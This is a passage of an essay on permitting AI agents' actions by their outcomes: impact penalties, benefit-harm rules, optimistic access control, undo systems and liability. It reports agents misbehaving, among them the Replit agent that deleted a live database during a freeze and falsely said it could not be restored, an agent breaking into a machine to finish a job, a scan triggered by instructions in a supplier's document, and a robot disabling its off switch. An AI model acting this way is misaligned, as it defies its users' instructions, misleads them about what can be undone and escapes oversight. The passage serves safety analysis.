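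An owner who ignored that advice could still be at fault in case D. Nobody intended the break-in, but an owner who relaxed an agent's safeguards, knew it could reach machines outside the job and took no precautions may have been reckless in the Model Penal Code's sense. A vendor can't detect that recklessness from the wording of the request, which was innocent, but can make it less likely by requiring a sandbox or a list of permitted machines before granting the wider access.

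## Permission by outcome

A vendor can also ignore the user's intent and judge an agent's actions by their results. It can predict the results and stop any action that looks harmful, which can prevent damage, but the prediction may be wrong. Or it can let the agent act, examine what happened, and then repair or punish any damage. The vendor can then judge from facts, but too late to prevent irreversible damage.

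### Penalising side effects

Researchers were trying to predict side effects before language-model agents existed. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagine a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong goal. The designers can correct the goal later, but that won't help if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. They also can't list everything the robot should leave alone. Turner and colleagues therefore want the robot to keep its ability to pursue other goals, because an action that makes many goals harder to achieve will probably do the same to the one the designers intended.

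Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

Suppose a company's agent has to free some space on a full disk. The numbers in this table are invented.

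| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Compress old logs | Delete the customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' questions | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Pay the staff | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Find the cause of last week's fault | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 1 | 17 |

The agent divides each penalty by the total for doing nothing (24 here), multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the result from the reward for its main task. Suppose deleting the database earns a reward of 1 because it frees the most space, and compressing the logs earns 0.8. With a weight of 0.67, the default in the experiments, deletion scores 1 − 0.67 × 17/24, or about 0.53. Compression scores about 0.77, so the agent compresses the logs.

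The penalty applies to both gains and losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals. A robot that disables its off switch can achieve more on almost every goal than one about to be shut down, and Turner and colleagues want to penalize that gain.

Tests of the method used five tiny grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck or bumping into a person. An ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three of the five. A version of the new method that looked several steps ahead avoided it in all five, even though its auxiliary goals were random.

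A simpler version that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives the agent a point for every step it stays on, and each later point is worth 0.4% less than the one before. If the agent disables the switch now, it can expect 250 points. If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so it can expect 249. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is only 1, although the real choice is between 250 points and being shut down. An office agent that deletes a backup poses a similar problem, because nobody needs the backup until the original fails.

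This is early work, and nobody can calculate Q-values for everything a real company might want to do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the Q-values with scores from other models and makes the agent more cautious after each observed harm. In one text game, this lowered the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward from 54 to 49. The method needs someone to observe the harm, assumes that the default action is harmless, and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

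### Weighing benefit against harm

An impact penalty measures how much an action changes, which isn't the same as how bad the change is. A more direct rule is to allow an action if

b > p × h × (1 − r)

where b is the benefit, p the chance of harm, h the size of the harm, and r the share of it that someone can undo.

Suppose an agent proposes to run a clean-up script on the customer database. The script would save £10 of someone's time, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out data worth £100,000. Without a backup, the expected loss is £100, so the rule forbids the script. If a backup would recover 95% of the value (r = 0.95), the expected loss falls to £5 and the rule allows it. The decision changes at r = 0.9.

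This makes a good case for backups, but the rule depends on accurate estimates. In the next table, the company estimates an expected loss of £5 but gets one number wrong.

| What the company got wrong | True value | True expected loss | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | £5 | Allow |
| Chance of harm | 0.003 instead of 0.001 | £15 | Refuse |
| Size of harm | £1,000,000 instead of £100,000 | £50 | Refuse |
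| Share that can be undone | 0.5 instead of 0.95 | £50 | Refuse |

Small chances are hard to measure. If the true chance of an accident were 3 in 1,000 per run, about one in 20 companies that each completed 1,000 trial runs would see no accidents. Trials with benign documents also reveal little about hijacking, because an attacker writes the document to cause harm.

Averages can mislead even when they are correct. Suppose 95 accidents in 100 are fully reversible and the other five are irreversible, so r averages 0.95. If each irreversible accident costs £1,000,000 and each of the others costs about £53,000, the average harm is still £100,000. The rule gives an expected loss of £5, but the true figure is £50. This pattern is plausible because an accident that destroys the backups along with the data is both larger and harder to reverse.

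The rule also adds together different people's gains and losses. In case B, the owner might gain more from the competitor's passwords than the competitor loses, and the rule would then allow the attack. Preventing this means excluding benefits that come from wronging others, which again requires the definition of misuse.

### Optimistic access control

If prediction is this difficult, a company could let people act and then check what they did. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes an employee who arrives early to print an urgent proposal and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. Only the system administrator is allowed to change them back, and the administrator isn't there. Under ordinary access control, the employee can't fix the settings and misses the deadline.

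Povey distinguishes three kinds of action. The rules allow legitimate actions and forbid dangerous ones. Questionable actions may be reasonable but need rights the user doesn't normally have. "Optimistic" access control still blocks dangerous actions, but it allows questionable ones and records them. If the administrator later disagrees with an action, they can reverse it, reprimand the user, or withdraw the privilege.

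To make this safe, Povey requires each such action to have a "compensating transaction", a second action that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also identify the user and keep a log that nobody can rewrite. Povey built a prototype that could reverse changes to files on Solaris, a version of the Unix operating system.

The scheme assumes that most users behave well and seldom need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage. Povey thought it might suit hospitals, where delay can do harm, but not financial systems, where the risk of fraud is too great. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, point out that too little access can stop people from doing their jobs.

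All three assumptions are harder to meet with an agent. A hijacked agent isn't a well-behaved user, even if its owner is. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day may need questionable ones every hour, and many of its actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating transaction. Someone must also decide which actions are dangerous. If the company classifies password guessing as dangerous, the agent can't carry out the audit in case A. If the company classifies it as questionable, the system allows all four cases and the administrator has to sort them out later.

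### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have used a form of optimistic access for years. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need records the doctor normally has no right to open, so many records systems have an emergency override. People call using it "breaking the glass", after the panes that cover fire alarms. The hospital is supposed to review each use afterward.

In practice, staff often override the rules when there is no emergency. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital's electronic patient records and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The logs were so large, and the recorded reasons so uninformative, that checking them for misuse was impractical.

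Australia had similar trouble with My Health Record, its national digital health record system. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* (2019) reports that emergency access rose from 80 uses in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. It also reports the national auditor's finding that only 8.2% of uses were for the intended purpose.

OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024), a report by Australia's privacy regulator, describes a later survey of 300 clinics and pharmacies, each chosen because central records showed it had used emergency access in 2022. Yet 65% of those that answered the question said they hadn't used it that year. Only 28% made a record each time, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 that had a written policy on keeping records of emergency access, almost half didn't keep any.

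These figures don't prove that most of the overrides harmed patients. Some staff may have had the patient's consent, which 65 of the organisations gave as a reason for using the override. But an action can't be judged afterwards unless someone reviews it, and most of these organisations weren't reviewing their overrides.

Checking can work well if it is prompt. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees of a large medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. About half received an email the same night telling them that their access had been detected. During the seven-month study, 2% of this group did it again, compared with 40% of those who received no email. Although this was ordinary snooping rather than emergency access, and one of the researchers worked for Protenus,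 which sells this kind of monitoring, the difference is very large.

The email presumably worked because the employees remembered it and feared what might follow. An agent that starts each job with an empty context won't remember an earlier warning unless someone adds it to the standing instructions or retrains the model. However, a company can have software examine every action an agent takes, which few hospitals could afford to do with people. Rostad and Edsberg also found that overrides for which staff had given a proper reason were useful, because they showed which kinds of access the normal rules ought to allow. A company could likewise review its agent's questionable actions and widen or narrow the agent's permissions accordingly.

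### Letting an agent act and undoing its mistakes

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, applied the optimistic approach to language models. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check the code that will produce it, much as it is easier to taste a cake than to judge it from the recipe. Their software, GoEx, runs an agent's actions and gives the user a way to reverse them. It handles three kinds of action differently:

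- **Databases.** GoEx can hold a change open until the user confirms or cancels it, which guarantees a clean reversal but slows the database down. Alternatively, a language model writes a second command to reverse the first, and GoEx tries the pair on a small artificial copy.
- **Files.** GoEx can save versions with Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes, as long as the agent stays inside one folder. It can also have a model write a command to reverse the change, as with databases.
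- **Online services.** GoEx looks up a reversing command in a table, such as one that deletes a Slack message the agent has just sent. If the table has no entry, a model suggests a command, and GoEx records whether it worked.

Patil and colleagues accept that a model's suggested reversal is not guaranteed to work, but say that it can be wrong "at most once", since GoEx will record the failure. Even one failure could be serious if it involves the payroll. For cases that need certainty, developers can restrict the agent to commands they have already confirmed to be reversible.

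When an action can't be reversed, GoEx relies on "damage confinement", or limiting the worst that can happen. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not the risk of giving the agent access to a bank account. GoEx confines damage by giving the agent credentials only for the services that the user's request mentions, which the first version found by searching the request for each service's name. So for irreversible actions, the outcome-based scheme falls back on capability-based permission.

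Patil and colleagues also recommend that online services offer a "dry run", which shows what a command would change without changing anything. A dry run works for a database but not for an email, because the service can't preview what the recipient will do.

Undo has since become a standard feature of coding agents. In September 2025 Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, which save the user's code before each change so that the user can restore it. They cover edits made with the agent's editing tools, but not files that it changes or deletes through shell commands. STRATUS, a research system from the same year that repairs faults in cloud services, automatically reverses repairs that leave the service worse off.

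### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, posted on X as he built an application with an agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' projects. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When he asked about restoring it, the agent said a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

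Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the company had backups and was starting to automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. It was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

This was overreach, since nobody had attacked the agent and its user had told it to stop. In the rule above, r was high, but the agent estimated it at zero. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data for no reason. It would be worse for an agent to report wrongly that a deletion is reversible. The estimate should therefore come from the backup system, preferably after someone has tested a restore. Masad's separation of the databases is damage confinement, and it would help even if every backup failed.

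### Harm that an undo misses

A backup can restore a file that an agent has deleted, but no one can undo the disclosure of its contents to a stranger. In *Crypto for optimistic transactions?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Baker (2018) points out that there is "no 'undo' for learning a bit of information", so nobody can truly roll back a transaction that accidentally discloses something. Baker asks whether encryption could keep the information locked until both sides commit to the transaction. That might suit a negotiation between two companies, but an agent has to read most information to use it.

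This is a serious limit, because many of the worst things an agent can do are disclosures. Changing a stolen password makes the stolen copy useless, so r can be high for passwords if the owner notices the theft quickly, but it is close to zero for medical records or a trade secret.

Other harm takes time to appear. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a small vending machine in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. No single sale was a disaster, so a reviewer who judged each one separately might have approved them all. Delay also limits how much can be undone. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers that its agent has been corrupting invoices for 40, every backup contains errors.

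Judging permission by results is unfair as well as unsafe, because results depend partly on luck. Suppose two owners give careless agents the same excessive access. One agent deletes an empty test folder, and the other deletes the payroll. The owners took the same risk, but only the second would be punished, and nobody would learn from the first case. UK AISI found no real-world harm from its agent's attack on a public software project, but anyone who dismissed the incident for that reason would have missed a clear warning. OpenAI's safety bounty partly avoids this problem by accepting reports of plausible harm, though the harm must also be material.

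A company can reduce the role of luck by judging an action on what a sensible person would have expected beforehand. This is fairer, but it relies on prediction again, with the same uncertain p and h.

### Liability and incident reports

Liability is an old way of judging actions by their results. People can act without asking permission, but must pay if they wrongfully cause harm. In theory, someone who expects to pay for accidents will take every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

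In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed why this fails when people can't pay for all the harm they might do. Suppose a £60 precaution would remove the 1 in 1,000 chance of a £100,000 loss. The expected loss is £100, so the precaution is worth buying. But a firm with only £20,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is £20 and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Such a firm also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

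Agents make this more common, because a firm with few assets can now rent an agent that can damage many other people's systems in an afternoon. The agent can't pay for the damage because it owns nothing. Legislators could require such firms to carry insurance, or make the vendor pay some of the damages, since vendors have more money and more control over how the agent behaves.

A court must also establish who caused the harm. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for managing the risks of agents, distinguishes three ways a system can fail: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or one of its tools malfunctions. Any of these can lead to the same leaked file or broken service. Gardhouse and colleagues call a related difficulty the "many hands" problem. One company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third puts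 it to work, so responsibility is divided among firms that each know only part of what happened. Experiments such as re-running the agent without the suspicious document can help establish the cause. Good logs also help, but someone has to keep them before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

Incident reporting is milder, because a company must disclose bad results but not necessarily pay for them. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

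These deadlines are short compared with the almost three months that passed before the Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal. But California's law is aimed at extreme events. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, for example, so the break-in in case D would probably not qualify. The duty to report also falls on the model's developer, which may never hear what a customer's agent did. Broader reporting could supply better estimates of how often agents cause harm and how large that harm is. Without them, a company that applies the rule for weighing benefit against harm is mostly guessing at p and h.

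### The four cases

The table applies prediction, undo and liability to the company's agent.

| Case | Predicted harm | What someone can undo | Who might have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: audit of the company's machines | Low | The agent can log out, and the owner wanted the results | Nobody, unless something breaks |
| B: attack on a competitor | Low if the prediction covers only damage to machines | The competitor can change its passwords if it finds out | The owner, if the competitor can prove it |
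| C: scan set off by a supplier's document | Low unless the results leave the company | The company can change its passwords, but can't recall results that have left | The supplier, the vendor or the company itself |
| D: break-in to finish a job | Depends on what is on the locked machine | The agent can delete its copy of the file, but nobody can undo the reading | Usually nobody outside the company, since the machine is its own |

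The scheme is most useful in case D. If the agent changes something on the locked machine, the company can restore it, and the owner has good reason to investigate. The owner may even decide that the break-in was worth it. An owner who often decides this is like the hospitals whose staff override the rules every day, and should probably give the agent proper access to the machine.

In case C, the outcome depends on where the information goes. If the scan's results stay inside the company, the owner has received an unrequested audit. An outcome-based rule would give little reason to object, even though instructions in the next document could exploit the same weakness and cause real damage. The harmless result is again a matter of luck, and a company that waited for harm before repairing its agent would be relying on strangers to make harmless requests.

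Cases A and B may leave the same traces, namely some login attempts and a list of weak accounts. No files change and no service stops. An impact penalty wouldn't separate the cases either, because access to ten more machines increases what the agent can do by about the same amount whoever owns them. The lists may later have very different effects, since one user will fix passwords with the list and the other may steal designs with it. But those effects depend on what each user does next, possibly without the agent, and the competitor may never discover where the thief got the password.

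The rule can block case B in time only if it counts the unauthorised login itself as a harm, even if no damage follows. Many countries' computer crime laws already do so. But examining the machine for damage doesn't show whether a login was authorised, so the vendor would still need proof of the owner's consent before the scan begins.
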